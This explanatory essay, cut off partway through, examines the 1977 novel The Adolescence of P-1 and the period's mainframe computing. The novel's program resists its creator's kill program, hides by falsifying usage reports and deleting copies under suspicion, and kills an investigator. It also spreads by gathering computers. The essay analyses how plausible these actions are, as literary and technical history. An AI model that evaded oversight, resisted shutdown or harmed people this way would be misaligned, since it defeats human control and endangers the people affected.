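# The Adolescence of P-1: a 1977 novel about a program that spreads, hides and gathers computing power

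## The novel and the computers it describes

*The Adolescence of P-1* is a 1977 science fiction novel by Thomas J. Ryan about a student at a Canadian university who writes a program to break into large computers. The program copies itself between machines over telephone lines and hides from the people who run them. In about three years it becomes a thinking being that wants to stay alive. Ryan set the story only a few years before its publication and featured equipment that his first readers could have come across at work.

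That equipment has dated badly, and nearly everyone who reviews the book now mentions it. People still read the book, many of them programmers. On Goodreads' page for *The Adolescence of P-1*, a machine-learning specialist at the defence contractor L3 Technologies credits their career to reading it in high school in 1980. Another reader there offers probably the best reason the book has survived, which is that other novelists had written about intelligent computers, but Ryan tried to explain how one might come about, even if he got it wrong. Readers often shelve it with David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Ryan's is the latest of the three, and SF Encyclopedia's *Ryan, Thomas J* notes that Brunner had already written about computer viruses.

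### Ryan and the editions

Little is known about Ryan. He was born in Canada on 1 January 1942 and later moved to the United States, according to SF Encyclopedia. Kirkus Reviews (1977) repeated a description of him as "a trouble-shooter in the computer industry", and according to a reader-written note on Goodreads, he lived in Garden Grove, California, when the book came out. No second novel by him is known. The critic James Davis Nicoll, who knows the University of Waterloo well, complained in Reactor's *SFF Works Linked by One Canadian University* (2019) that nobody there knew more about Ryan than his name, although a campus newspaper had reviewed the book.

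Nicoll (2017), in *Creeping Through the System*, thought it plain from the novel that Ryan knew the Waterloo of the early 1970s intimately. A Goodreads reviewer who arrived on campus shortly after the period of the story was less impressed, because Ryan puts the university in Kitchener, the city next door, and London, Ontario, six miles to the south, when it is about sixty miles to the west. The reviewer still guesses that Ryan had spent time in the mathematics faculty's computer centre.

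Macmillan published the hardcover at $8.95, and its Collier imprint published a trade paperback at $4.95. Both had 280 pages and, according to Author Wars' *The Adolescence of P-1*, came out at the same time. Kirkus gives the release date as 29 November 1977. Ace published a mass-market paperback in August 1979, which Author Wars lists at 373 pages, and Baen published another in July 1985, at 287 pages. Because the lengths differ, a page number cited from the Ace paperback will not lead to the same passage in the other editions. The back cover of the Baen edition advertised the 1984 television film, *Hide and Seek*.

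### The story

In 1974 Gregory Burgess, an aimless student at the University of Waterloo, discovers the mainframe, a large computer that the whole university shares. He breaks into it and writes a program to break into other computers. The university catches and expels him. He rents time on commercial machines and improves the program until it escapes, then gets scared and sends a command to kill it. When the program stops responding, he assumes it is dead.

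Nearly three years later, Gregory is a programmer at a company called American File Drawer when its mainframe stops working and types CALL GREGORY. The program has spread through most of the large computers in the United States, and it can talk. It pays Gregory and his wife, Linda, to develop a new kind of memory big enough to hold all of it. It also wants Pi Delta, a secret military computing centre, as its home. John Burke, a Navy investigator, traces a break-in there to Gregory. Gregory goes to Pi Delta with the memory's inventor and persuades the program to guard the site. The program decides that Burke is a threat and crashes his plane by falsifying a flight controller's screen.

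When the military attacks, the program fights back with hidden explosives, then agrees to let the soldiers in to avoid more deaths. They kill Gregory as he tries to stop them from destroying the program, and the program blows up the building. Months later, Linda types "p 1" at a terminal in Waterloo, and the terminal prints "cool it" in pig Latin.

Summaries differ on some details, including the date of the reunion. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011) puts it in late 1976, while others put it in 1977.

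The program has two names. Once inside the university's computer, Gregory sets aside a stretch of its memory for his experiments and labels it P-1, a name cryptic enough for the operators to pass over. He calls the program he builds there The System. Each time The System captures another computer, it marks out a new P-1 on that machine and installs itself inside. By the time it contacts Gregory again, it is calling itself P-1, which Kirkus expands as "Privileged One". Ryan still uses "The System" on page 109 of the Ace edition, when the program is reading three newspapers a day. The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer quotes that passage in his blog post *The Adolescence of P-1* (2009). Kirkus calls the program P-1 from the start, which is more convenient because every computer in the book also has an operating system.

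### Mainframes, cards and core

Almost every computer in the novel comes from IBM, and most belong to the System/360, a family of mainframes that the company launched on 7 April 1964. Before then, according to IBM's own history of the machine, customers who bought a new computer had to scrap their old programs. The six models announced that day differed fiftyfold in performance, yet a program written for one could run on the others. Customers liked this because they could move to a bigger machine without rewriting everything. It also helps Ryan's plot, because a program that could take over one common machine would have many similar machines to spread to. IBM already held about two-thirds of the American market in 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*.

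Waterloo did have such a computer. The university installed a System/360 Model 75 in 1967, and the university's *Red Room History* calls it the largest computer in Canada at the time. It stood in a red room with windows along the upper walls, so that visitors could look down on it. Students could not go in. They typed their programs on keypunches, which cut holes in stiff paper cards, and carried the deck to a counter. According to the University of Waterloo's *Cafeteria Style Computing*, an operator fed the deck into a reader that took 1,000 cards a minute, and the student moved along the line to a printer, collected the results, and went round to the other side to pick up the cards. The centre processed 5,000 to 7,000 jobs a day this way.

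So an ordinary student dealt with the computer only at a counter. The alternative was a terminal, which in 1974 usually meant an electric typewriter wired to the computer. The user typed a line and the computer typed one back, on paper. Screens were less common. This is why the most dramatic messages in the novel are typed out noisily on paper.

The main working memory of these computers was called core, after the tiny magnetic rings, strung on wires, that each stored one bit. Programmers kept the word after chips had replaced the rings. The first System/360 models had only between 8,000 and 524,000 characters of memory, at one byte per character, so people counted memory in K, units of 1,024 bytes. IBM graded its compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, by the minimum memory each needed. A compiler marked E needed 32,768 bytes and one marked H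 needed 262,144.

In the novel, somebody asks how big a computer's "brain" is and is told that it is "just under three megabytes". Ryan's figure was close to the memory of a real machine of the period. According to the University of Waterloo's *Chronology*, in July 1974 the university received a System/370 Model 158, from the IBM family that followed the System/360, with two megabytes. *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014 (4/5)* (2014), the review that quotes the exchange, treats the figure as comically dated.

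Disks held much more data than core memory but took longer to access. The drive that IBM introduced for the System/360 in 1964 stored 7.25 megabytes on a removable pack. Ryan's narrator describes a site with forty-eight megabytes of storage as "massive". No single IBM machine of 1974 had close to that much core, but seven disk packs would have been enough.

### Time-sharing and the telephone

Mainframes were too expensive to leave idle while one person thought. Time-sharing kept them busy by switching the computer among many users at terminals, giving each a small slice of processor time. It switched fast enough that each user seemed to have the machine alone. IBM built a version of the System/360 for time-sharing, the Model 67, and promised its users ["almost instantaneous turnaround"](#).

 

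An institution did not have to own a computer to use one like this. A former student recalled that in the mid-1970s the University of Regina's computer science department bought time for its classes on someone else's Xerox computer, and that students entered their programs on cards or at teletype terminals (University of Regina, 2010). Commercial services sold time by the hour to anyone who could pay. Gregory turns to these services after his expulsion, because he can use them with an account, a terminal and a telephone, without an operator seeing him.

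The telephone mattered because a terminal could be a long way from the computer. A 1975 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of digitised newspapers, describes a terminal at Lincoln College that read punched cards, sent their contents down a telephone line to the university's central machine, and printed the results. Long-distance calls were expensive, and companies such as Tymnet sold a way to avoid them. A customer dialled a local number, and Tymnet combined the typing of dozens of users and carried it across the country to the computer each of them wanted. Clifford Stoll, who spent months tracking an intruder through that network in the 1980s, points out in The Christian Science Monitor's *Excerpt From `The Cuckoo's Egg'* the drawback that a person who came in over Tymnet might be anywhere.

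In both cases the line connected a user to a distant computer, but Ryan's program needs a line between computers that can carry a working copy of the program.

### The supervisor

On the System/360, the supervisor kept people who shared the computer from damaging each other's work. It was the part of the operating system that handed out memory, loaded programs and ran the disks, printers and telephone lines. Gregory's whole project in the novel is to get control of the supervisor.

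IBM's *OS360 Introduction* (1972), a manual for customers, explains how the protection worked. The processor was always in one of two states. In the "problem state" it ran ordinary programs, including payrolls, student exercises and even IBM's own compilers. In the "supervisor state" it ran the supervisor. Some instructions, including those that operated devices or set the protection on memory, worked only in the supervisor state. IBM called these privileged instructions, and an ordinary program that tried to use one got an error.

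A student's program could not read a disk directly. Instead, it issued a supervisor call, an instruction that interrupted the program, switched the processor into the supervisor state and passed control to the supervisor, along with a record of where the program had stopped. The supervisor read the disk and then gave control back to the same program or, on a machine running several jobs, to a different one. The supervisor also took control when an interruption came without any request, for instance when a device finished its work or the hardware detected an error.

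IBM put up the barrier because a program with free use of the privileged instructions could interfere with other programs or with the supervisor itself. Even a mistake in a student's program might do this. The supervisor also kept a record of every program in the machine and the memory and devices each was using. An intruder who controlled the supervisor could take whatever he liked and then alter the record. Kirkus compares access to the supervisor with access to a bank vault, and P-1 with a passkey to every bank in town. If anything, the comparison understates the intruder's power, since access to a vault does not usually include control of the bank's records.

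IBM deliberately left some openings in the barrier. Key parts of the supervisor sat in protected memory, but that protection was optional in MFT, one version of the operating system. Two IBM programs that scheduled the work ran mostly like ordinary programs but could write into memory reserved for the supervisor. A machine's safety therefore depended partly on how its owners had set it up, though these openings alone don't show how to break in.

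Gregory's roommate doesn't think it can be done. When Gregory asks whether he has ever tried, the roommate says no and compares it to flying without an airplane.

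## How the program teaches itself to break into a computer

Gregory gets the idea for P-1 from a boast by his friend Mike. Early in the novel, Mike lists some of the things he could teach Gregory, including the gestation period of an elephant and "how to teach a matchbox to win at tic-tac-toe". Later, when Gregory wants a program that can find its own way into the supervisor, he remembers the remark and asks how the matchbox works. Mike has to think about it, then gives a rough explanation and tells him to look up an article in *Scientific American*.

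The article is a real one, Martin Gardner's *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (1962), from his mathematical games column in the March issue. Mike thinks it came out about four years ago. If Gregory asks him in 1974, as the usual dating of the story implies, Mike is off by about eight years.

Gardner's column already contains much of the novel's plot. It opens with a story by Ambrose Bierce in which an inventor wins a game against his chess-playing robot and the robot strangles him. Gardner then says that the greatest threat of unpredictable behaviour comes from computers that learn, because they do what they have learned rather than what anyone told them to do, and the programmer soon loses track of what is inside them.

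### Michie's matchboxes

The machines that Gardner describes in detail are harmless. Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, wanted to study how a machine could learn by trial and error. By 1960 he was a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Machine Learning Explained*, points out that working in surgical science gave him little influence in getting computer time. Michie built his machine from matchboxes instead and called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, after the British name for tic-tac-toe.

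MENACE always moves first. The front of each box has a drawing of one position the machine might face, and inside are coloured beads, with a colour for each square it could play in. To find the machine's move, the operator picks the box that matches the board, shakes it and tilts it. The beads roll towards a V-shaped partition at the front, and the bead that reaches the point of the V decides the move. The operator leaves the box open, the human opponent replies, and the operator goes to the box for the new position.

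After the game, the operator adjusts the boxes that are still open, using the amounts in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963). After a win, the operator adds three beads of the colour played to each open box, and after a draw, one. After a loss, the operator removes the bead that decided each move. Moves that have led to wins therefore come up more often, and those that have led to losses less often.

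A player's last move before a defeat is more likely to have caused it than the first move. Michie allowed for this by putting four beads of each colour in the opening box, three in the boxes for the second move, two for the third and one for the fourth. Removing one bead makes a big difference to a box that started with only one of each colour.

Sources give different numbers of boxes. Michie gives 287, Gardner rounds this to 300, and Brooks gets 304, the number used in every later copy he found on the web. Michie treated rotated and mirrored boards as the same position. If he had not, Brooks puts the number at 2,201.

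In its first tournament MENACE played 220 games against Michie over two days. According to Gardner, it was drawing consistently after the 20th game. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it, which worked until the machine adapted to those too, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. Brooks could not get MENACE to improve as quickly when he simulated it on a computer, and he suspects that Michie chose his games carefully to train it.

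### One box over six games

Suppose a box starts with three red, three blue and three green beads, so each of three moves has a one-in-three chance. The table shows the box over six games in which this position comes up, under Michie's rewards.

| Game | Bead drawn | Result | Red, blue, green beads afterwards | Chance of red | Chance of blue | Chance of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3, 3, 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
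| 1 | Red | Loss | 2, 3, 3 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | Blue | Win | 2, 6, 3 | 18.2% | 54.5% | 27.3% |
| 3 | Green | Loss | 2, 6, 2 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | Blue | Win | 2, 9, 2 | 15.4% | 69.2% | 15.4% |
| 5 | Red | Loss | 1, 9, 2 | 8.3% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| 6 | Blue | Loss | 1, 8, 2 | 9.1% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

By the fourth game, two wins have raised the chance of drawing blue from one in three to more than two in three. The defeat in game 6 lowers it only slightly, because a win adds three beads and a loss removes only one. Once wins have added beads for a choice that works, the box can still favor that choice after quite a few losses.

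The beads are the machine's entire memory. As Brooks points out, nothing in MENACE represents three in a row, although that is the first thing anyone would explain to a child learning the game.

### Hexapawn

Gardner doubted that many readers would collect 300 matchboxes, so he designed a smaller game called hexapawn. Each player has three chess pawns on a three-by-three board. A pawn moves one square straight ahead or captures one square diagonally, as in chess. A player wins by getting a pawn to the far row, taking all the opponent's pawns, or leaving the opponent without a legal move. Draws are impossible. The machine moves second and needs only 24 boxes, each starting with one bead for every legal move.

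Gardner also changed the learning rule. His machine gets nothing for winning. When it loses, the operator takes away only the bead for its last move, so it cannot lose in exactly that way again. An empty box means that every move from that position has proved fatal, and the machine resigns when it gets there. The operator then removes the bead for the move before, so the blame works its way back through the game. (Brooks credits a more general method for dividing up praise and blame to Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989, twelve years after the novel.)

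In the 50-game match that Gardner charts, the machine lost 11 of the first 36 games, by which time it had learned to play perfectly. Stuart Hight of Bell Telephone Laboratories got a similar result with nim, a game in which players take counters from piles. His machine used 18 matchboxes and played almost perfectly after about 30 games.

Hexapawn is a better precedent than MENACE for Gregory's idea, since a program that breaks into computers will have to learn mostly from failure. But the hexapawn machine works because the game is tiny. Gardner cut chess down to the smallest board that still allows every legal kind of move, and even that game was far too complex for a matchbox machine. Michie's own method similarly required that the choice points be few enough to list one by one.

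### From tic-tac-toe to the supervisor

Mike gets some of this wrong. He describes a box for each move, with two colours of bead for yes and no, whereas Michie had a box for each position and a colour for each move. Mike also leaves out draws, describing only how the boxes gain beads after a win and lose them after a loss.

After breaking into the university's mainframe by hand, Gregory develops the idea further in software. *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018), published by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a program that modifies itself to try to learn how best to become the supervisor. P-1 records each failed attempt and adjusts later ones accordingly. In matchbox terms, the things it tries are the moves, control of the supervisor is a win, and everything else is a loss.

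The comparison is weak when it comes to the labels on the boxes. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, but a computer's state includes everything in its memory. Even for the smallest of the first System/360s, the number of possible memory patterns has more than 19,000 digits. Most of the differences between those patterns would not matter to an intruder, but somebody has to decide which ones do. Michie did this for MENACE when he worked out which boards were equivalent. Brooks argues that every successful use of machine learning depends on similar work by people, and Gregory would have had to do a great deal of it.

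The results are a worse problem than the labels. In tic-tac-toe, even a player who moves at random gets a useful mixture of wins, draws and losses. Before any training, Brooks's simulated MENACE won 59 percent of its games against a random opponent, drew 13 percent and lost 28 percent. Against a perfect opponent, which nobody can beat, it still drew 24 percent. Those draws were enough for it to learn from, and with one bead added for each, it usually took only about 200 games to start drawing every time.

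When a program tries things at random on the supervisor, no outcome falls between success and failure, as a draw does in a game. If every attempt fails, the box of nine beads described earlier loses one bead each time. After three failures, one with each colour, the box holds two beads of each, so the chance of picking each colour is the same as at the start. After nine failures, the box is empty.

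Oliver Child, a high-school student in Brussels, had this problem with a machine he built and described in Chalkdust's *Menace*. He trained a computer version against a perfect opponent, and it lost so often that the box for the empty board ran out of beads and it could no longer begin a game. Child put more beads in the box, which solved the problem but made the machine learn more slowly. Brooks avoided the problem by never taking the last bead.

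Michie devised a more elegant answer, though for a different purpose. He changed a version of MENACE that ran on a Pegasus 2 computer so that it compared each result with its recent record. A win scored +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the program kept a running average of past scores. It stored the chance of each move as odds. After a game, it multiplied those odds by a number M, greater than 1, raised to the power of the new score minus the average.

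For a program that has always lost, the average is −1. Another loss gives a power of 0, and since M to the power 0 is 1, the odds don't change. A draw would multiply them by M and a win by M². This rule would suit P-1 better than the original because it stops the boxes from emptying and gives more weight to a rare success. But a program that has only ever failed would learn nothing from failing again.

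### What would help

P-1 remembers its failures, as the hexapawn machine does in effect, so it can at least avoid repeating them. How much this helps depends on how many things there are to try. Suppose a break-in needs five steps in the right order, with twenty possible actions at each step. That makes 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. If only one works, a program that picks sequences at random will need 3.2 million attempts on average. Never repeating a failure only halves that average, to 1.6 million.

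Michie's simulation played about one game a second, and at that speed 1.6 million attempts would take eighteen days of continuous running. If each attempt needed a separate job, Gregory would have needed the real computer centre at Waterloo to himself for more than seven months, at the rate it got through jobs.

The search would be much shorter if the computer gave some sign whenever the program got a step right, because the program could settle the first step before starting on the second. It would need at most twenty tries for each step, or a hundred altogether, and on average a little over fifty. A System/360 did give some feedback. It reported one error for a forbidden instruction and another for an attempt to write into protected memory, so a program could find out which rule it had broken, but not whether the attempt had come close.

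Gardner's column mentions a more promising model, which Gregory seems to have passed over. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers. According to Brooks, it had beaten the Connecticut state champion by 1961. The program judged each board on more than thirty measures of how well the game was going and learned how much weight to give each one, so it did not need a separate box for every position. To copy Samuel, Gregory would have had to find measures of how close a program was to controlling a machine.

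Reviews of the novel don't describe how P-1 teaches itself to break into a computer. According to Palo Alto Networks, P-1 proves that it has taken over a computer by capturing as much memory as it can and reporting back. The amount of memory captured measures how large a success was, but it doesn't help P-1 learn from the failed attempts that came before.

In the novel, each copy starts with everything the program has learned so far. If ten copies worked on ten machines and exchanged results, they could get through the 1.6 million attempts in a tenth of the time. The bigger gain would come after the first success. An intruder may need only one way in, unlike a tic-tac-toe player, who needs a good move for each of hundreds of positions. Many compatible System/360s were in use, and a method that worked on one had a fair chance of working on another.

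Gregory's own break-in gives P-1 a head start. The most believable reading of how P-1 learns is probably that it starts with a method Gregory has already made to work and uses trial and error to adapt it to machines that are set up a little differently.

Easy targets could still teach the program the wrong lessons. When Child trained his machine against random play, it sometimes won by luck, and the beads added after those wins reinforced moves that were not good. After 4,000 games against a random opponent, Brooks's MENACE beat that opponent 86 percent of the time. Against a perfect opponent, it still lost 72 percent of its games, compared with 76 percent before training. A program that had practised on carelessly run computers might likewise do little better than an untrained one against a well-guarded computer.

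### The experiment at Waterloo

Gregory first tries the program on one of the university's computers, a System/360 Model 30, and it fails. According to Palo Alto Networks, it also soon begins to interrupt the daily operation of the college's systems.

Trial and error on a shared computer was always likely to attract attention. When MENACE loses a game, it loses a bead, but a failed attempt on the supervisor can stop other people's work and lead the operators to investigate. The matchbox rule removes one bead whether a failure halts the machine or goes unnoticed, so the program doesn't learn from it to prefer failures that nobody notices.

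Gregory loses his place at the university because of the trial. The PorPor Books Blog says he is expelled, while Palo Alto Networks says he is "forced to drop out". He keeps working on the program at night and on weekends, using rented computers, and starts adding ways for it to avoid detection.

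## How the program spreads, hides and survives deletion

After his expulsion, Gregory rents time on an IBM System/360 at a commercial service bureau, and there his program finally takes control of a supervisor. Donald Byrd of Indiana University, who discussed the novel in Byte (1981), says Gregory hears about the matchboxes only after the expulsion, but other summaries put that conversation earlier. According to *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014*, Gregory is also banned from other shared mainframes, so he has good reason to want a program that nobody notices.

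Byte's review describes the break-in more exactly than the other reviews do, explaining that Gregory has to get a zero into his program's status word. A System/360 kept a status word for the running program, and one bit of it showed whether the program was in the problem state or the supervisor state. Zero meant the supervisor state, which would let Gregory's program use the privileged instructions. But the instruction for loading a new status word was itself privileged, so Gregory's program couldn't change the bit directly and had to get the supervisor to do it by mistake.

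When a subroutine has failed too often, the program replaces it with another from a stock that fills almost four reels of magnetic tape. Byrd estimates that four reels would hold about 800,000 lines of code. A programmer writing a hundred lines a day would need nearly twenty-two years to write that many, so presumably another program wrote most of the stock.

Once the bureau's computer accepts the program as its supervisor, Gregory has the computer submit the program as a job to other computers connected to it by telephone line, and the program takes those over as well. He still chooses the targets at this stage, but he then builds a second learning program that can do all of this without him.

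### The two aims

The new program's main goal is to acquire storage. In a passage that Byte quotes, Ryan says it would learn to break into supervisors over "teleprocessing facilities", the period's term for computing over telephone lines. It would take as much storage as it could "without interrupting the operation of the host", then look for a line to another computer. Its secondary goal is to avoid detection. If necessary, it would "delete itself entirely in the interest of the host's operation".

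In the passage, Gregory limits how much the program may take from each computer but not how much it may take in total. Once it has used up the spare room on one machine, it can get more only by moving to another, so the limit that protects each host also gives the program a reason to spread.

The program's aims of gaining storage and staying secret conflict, because every break-in is another chance for somebody to notice. Gregory ranks storage above secrecy, but the rule about deletion puts the host's work above both. He gives the program no instruction to stay alive. According to Byte, P-1 overrides its programming within 48 hours.

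### One cycle of copying

Byrd lists four parts of the finished program. One takes over supervisors, and an acquisition routine then apparently does the real supervisor's job. A "routine analyzer" works out what any block of machine instructions does, and a routine generator writes instructions for whatever function the program needs.

P-1 starts each cycle on a computer it already controls. As supervisor, it runs the telephone lines and can look for one that leads to another computer rather than a terminal. It then sends itself down that line as a job. On the new computer it runs in the problem state, like any other job, and has to break in again, starting with the methods that have worked before.

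If P-1 succeeds in taking over as supervisor, it installs a copy of itself, with everything it has learned so far, in a new P-1 area of memory. The new copy then starts looking for telephone lines of its own, while the old one keeps running where it was.

After P-1's acquisition routine replaces a computer's supervisor program, P-1 has to do that program's work at least as well as the original did. The computer still has payrolls to run and disks to read, and if it stops, somebody will investigate within minutes.

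The analyzer and the generator would let P-1 cope with computers that their owners had set up differently. It could read an unfamiliar routine, work out its purpose and write a replacement. Ryan's narrator says the generator supplies a necessary ingredient, creativity. This is the hardest part of the design to believe. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running, so an analyzer that understood *any* block of instructions is impossible. But P-1 could manage with much less, because IBM supplied the same few operating systems to thousands of customers, and an analyzer that recognised their common parts would often be enough. Byrd, comparing the book with James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), found that Ryan either didn't know about the real problems of artificial intelligence or didn't care about them.

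### From 114 computers to 20,000

Gregory starts transmitting the program into a large network in Chicago at 3:45 on 14 September 1974. He expects it to die out there. He can check its progress with a status command, a string beginning "rodtsasdt" that nobody would type by accident. The reply gives the number of computers P-1 controls and the total memory it has taken from them.

Palo Alto Networks quotes the last reply he gets as "CUR ALLOC 114" followed by "266098K". Its reviewer translates this as 144 systems, evidently a slip, because the other reviews also have 114. Kirkus Reviews says P-1 took over the 114 systems on its first day, while Byte says it needed two days.

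When P-1 contacts Gregory again, it reports about 20,000 mainframes with a total of 5,800 megabytes. The table shows how fast it must have grown. The rates are calculated from these figures and are not given by Ryan. The last row assumes that P-1 returns on 1 December 1976, since The PorPor Books Blog places its return in late 1976.

| Growth | Time taken | Average doubling time | Computers added per day |
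|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 114 | 1 day | 3.5 hours | 113 |
| 1 to 114 | 2 days | 7 hours | 57 |
| 114 to 20,000 | 3 years | 147 days | 18 |
| 114 to 20,000 | 2.2 years | 108 days | 25 |

Palo Alto Networks puts the final number of computers at 23,000, which hardly matters here, since it only shortens the 147 days to 143.

The early doubling depends on each new copy making more copies. Each copy needs to capture only one computer every three and a half hours to reach 114 in a day, whereas the original working alone would have had to capture one every thirteen minutes.

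If P-1 had kept doubling at that rate, it would have reached 20,000 computers in another 26 hours, or 52 if the first 114 took two days. Instead, it slows down so much that it would have finished sooner by adding computers steadily at its average rate for the first 114. That would have taken about six months, or a year on the slower timing.

P-1 probably doesn't slow down just because it runs out of computers to capture. As it spreads, more of the lines it tries lead to machines it already has, but this should slow it down only near the end. If there were 20,000 computers and any copy could reach any of them, P-1 would still have gone from 114 to 19,000 in less than two days at the faster rate, and in about three and a half days at the slower one.

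P-1 seems more likely to have run out of telephone lines. The first 114 computers may have been most of what it could reach from Chicago. It later discovers the telephone companies' switching systems, which let it grow again, presumably because it is no longer limited to existing lines between computers. According to Byte, P-1 controlled 7,700 systems at some point in 1975 or 1976. By then it had completed about six of the seven and a half doublings needed to grow from 114 to 20,000.

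The memory figures are harder to explain. Between the first report and the later one, the number of computers grows 175-fold but total memory only 22-fold, so the average falls from about 2.3 megabytes per computer to 0.29.

The early average, 2.3 megabytes, is the harder of the two to believe. Palo Alto Networks takes the 266,098K to be working memory. P-1 is supposed to take only what its hosts can spare, but 2.3 megabytes is more than the entire memory of the System/370 that Waterloo received that July. The figure would be easy to believe if it included disk space.

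The computers in the novel vary a lot in how much they can give P-1. At one site it takes eighteen megabytes at once. P-1 also keeps a history file, a record of its past decisions that it studies when making new ones. Ryan's figures for the file, quoted in *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014*, are 115 megabytes across two dozen systems, or nearly five megabytes per system. With only 0.29 megabytes on each, P-1 would have needed about 400 computers to hold the file. The average would fall if P-1 captured large sites first and thousands of small ones later, but no review attributes this explanation to Ryan.

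### Staying hidden

A program running on somebody else's computer can be noticed if it slows down the owner's work. P-1 tries to avoid this by taking only spare capacity. At one site it uses eighteen of the forty-eight megabytes of storage, more than a third, and Ryan says the computer's performance doesn't suffer at all.

This is believable for storage, because files in an empty part of a disk don't slow anyone down. It is less believable for processor time. P-1 can use the processor freely when a computer is idle, perhaps at night, but when other jobs are waiting, any time it takes delays them. Spare storage may also be needed later. If a customer arrives with a big job, P-1 has to make room, which it can do because, as supervisor, it receives every request for memory and can clear some space before granting it.

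The usage reports could also expose P-1. Service bureaus charged by use, so they had a commercial reason to track who was using what. P-1 now compiles the reports and falsifies them, but the figures still have to add up. If a site has paid for forty-eight megabytes, its report must account for all forty-eight, so P-1 has to list the eighteen it uses as free.

Palo Alto Networks adds that P-1 can disable the blinking lights on the computer's front panel, which might otherwise show an operator that a supposedly idle machine was busy. This is the least convincing of its methods, because the lights on a System/360 showed what the processor's circuits were doing. A program couldn't run while the panel looked idle.

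P-1 makes many long-distance calls, which leave records outside the computer and have to be paid for. Palo Alto Networks says it hides the cost through the banks' computers. Control of a bank would let P-1 pay a bill with money that nobody missed, but the telephone company would still send the bill, and a careful office manager might question the calls. P-1 would need to alter the telephone company's billing records as well. It can't do any of this until it has captured the right computers, so it is least able to hide its first calls, made when it is spreading fastest.

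If P-1 thinks that somebody suspects it, it deletes itself from that computer. This follows from Gregory's original rule about deletion. P-1 loses less by doing this as it spreads, because deleting one of 7,700 copies gives up only a little storage, while deleting the only copy would lose everything. The programmer who comes to investigate finds nothing wrong with the computer.

Most of these tricks work because people inspect a computer using its own software. Programmers now use the word "rootkit" for software that hides by changing what an operating system reports. The usual remedy is to start the machine from a clean copy of the operating system and examine the disks from there. The operators in the novel could also have done this if they had suspected anything.

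In a passage that Sawyer quotes, Ryan's narrator boasts that P-1 has bypassed "every security system on every computer in the US". Yet when P-1 uses two captured computers to find out about Pi Delta, the people there quickly discover the attempt, according to Byte. Hiding also becomes a burden. Palo Alto Networks describes P-1 growing annoyed at having to keep up the daily work of 23,000 mainframes while it is trying to learn.

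### The killer program

The success of September 1974 surprises and frightens Gregory. According to Kirkus Reviews, he tries desperately to get rid of the program before anyone recognises his role in it. He sends out a "killer" program meant to destroy P-1 wherever it has installed itself, and the status command then stops getting replies.

He takes the silence as proof that the killer has worked. The conclusion is understandable, because P-1 had always answered before. He had expected it to die anyway, and he had told it to delete itself if it got in a host's way, so any copies the killer missed might have removed themselves. He is also scared of being caught, so he has reason to want the matter closed.

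Gregory had built the program to avoid detection, and answering a status command would risk exposing it. If P-1 had learned to hide from everyone, including Gregory, it would be just as silent as if it had been deleted. To tell the difference, he needed evidence that didn't come from P-1. For example, someone could start one of the 114 computers from a clean tape and inspect its memory, but he could hardly ask for that without explaining why.

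The killer program had a similar weakness. Gregory sent it as an ordinary job, but P-1 was already the supervisor on every computer the killer reached, and the supervisor decides which programs run. The reviews don't explain how the killer fails, but P-1's control over what runs would be enough to explain it.

Even a killer that P-1 couldn't block would have had to be extremely thorough. Suppose it had a 99 percent chance of destroying the copy on each computer, and each attempt was independent. The chance of destroying all 114 copies would be 0.99 to the power of 114, or about 32 percent. If the chance on each computer were 95 percent, about six copies would survive on average, and at P-1's early rate of growth they could grow back to 114 in 15 to 30 hours. Gregory would have had to send the killer again and again, but he takes the silence as a sign that it has worked and stops.

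Gregory was also right to fear discovery, though it didn't happen in the way he imagined. While rewriting its own code, P-1 finds the name Gregory Burgess in the remarks, the notes programmers leave for human readers, and later uses it to track him down. Translating a program into machine instructions normally removes the remarks, so P-1 must have been carrying a copy of Gregory's original text. Anyone who had captured and read that text in 1974 could have found him too.

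Having many copies protects P-1's program better than its memories. Every captured computer has the program, so when P-1 loses one, it loses only some storage and whatever that copy had not yet passed on. But P-1 has spread a single history file across two dozen systems, and unless it keeps duplicates, losing any one system leaves a gap in its record of its own past. If each of the 24 systems had a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, the file would lose a piece on about one day in five.

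A reader on Goodreads argues that an intelligence on a network would never need to gather itself in one place. The history file suggests one reason it might well prefer to, which is that it would no longer have to fetch its memories over two dozen telephone lines. But P-1 could move into a single large computer without deleting its copies elsewhere. The novel's ending suggests that it does leave something behind, because it can still answer Linda in Waterloo months after the explosion at Pi Delta.

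## Whether 1970s networks could have carried such a program

In *Fiction->History*, a message to a mailing list on the history of the Internet, Sheldon (2015) recalled finding the plot too far-fetched when the novel was new. He knew Exec 8, the operating system of Univac's large computers, well and was sure that no program could take it over as the novel described. He assumed that the few other mainframe systems could not be taken over either. The networking seemed reasonable to him because he worked with the same methods. He found the people hardest to believe, because the plot needed large numbers of administrators who never cross-checked anything, approved bills without thinking and left doors unlocked.

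P-1 needs computers it can break into, lines between them, and staff who don't notice. Evidence from the period suggests that the novel is wrong about the break-ins, overestimates the networks, and is about half right about the staff.

### Breaking in

By 1977 several teams had searched the leading operating systems for weaknesses and published their general findings. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976), a study for the US National Bureau of Standards, covers three systems. OS/MVT, a version of IBM's operating system for the System/360, and Exec 8 were the most common large systems in federal computer centres. The third, TENEX, was written by the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman for the PDP-10 computer. According to the foreword, it was generally acknowledged that an experienced programmer with enough time on a system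 and detailed knowledge of its inner workings could break the security of most current systems.

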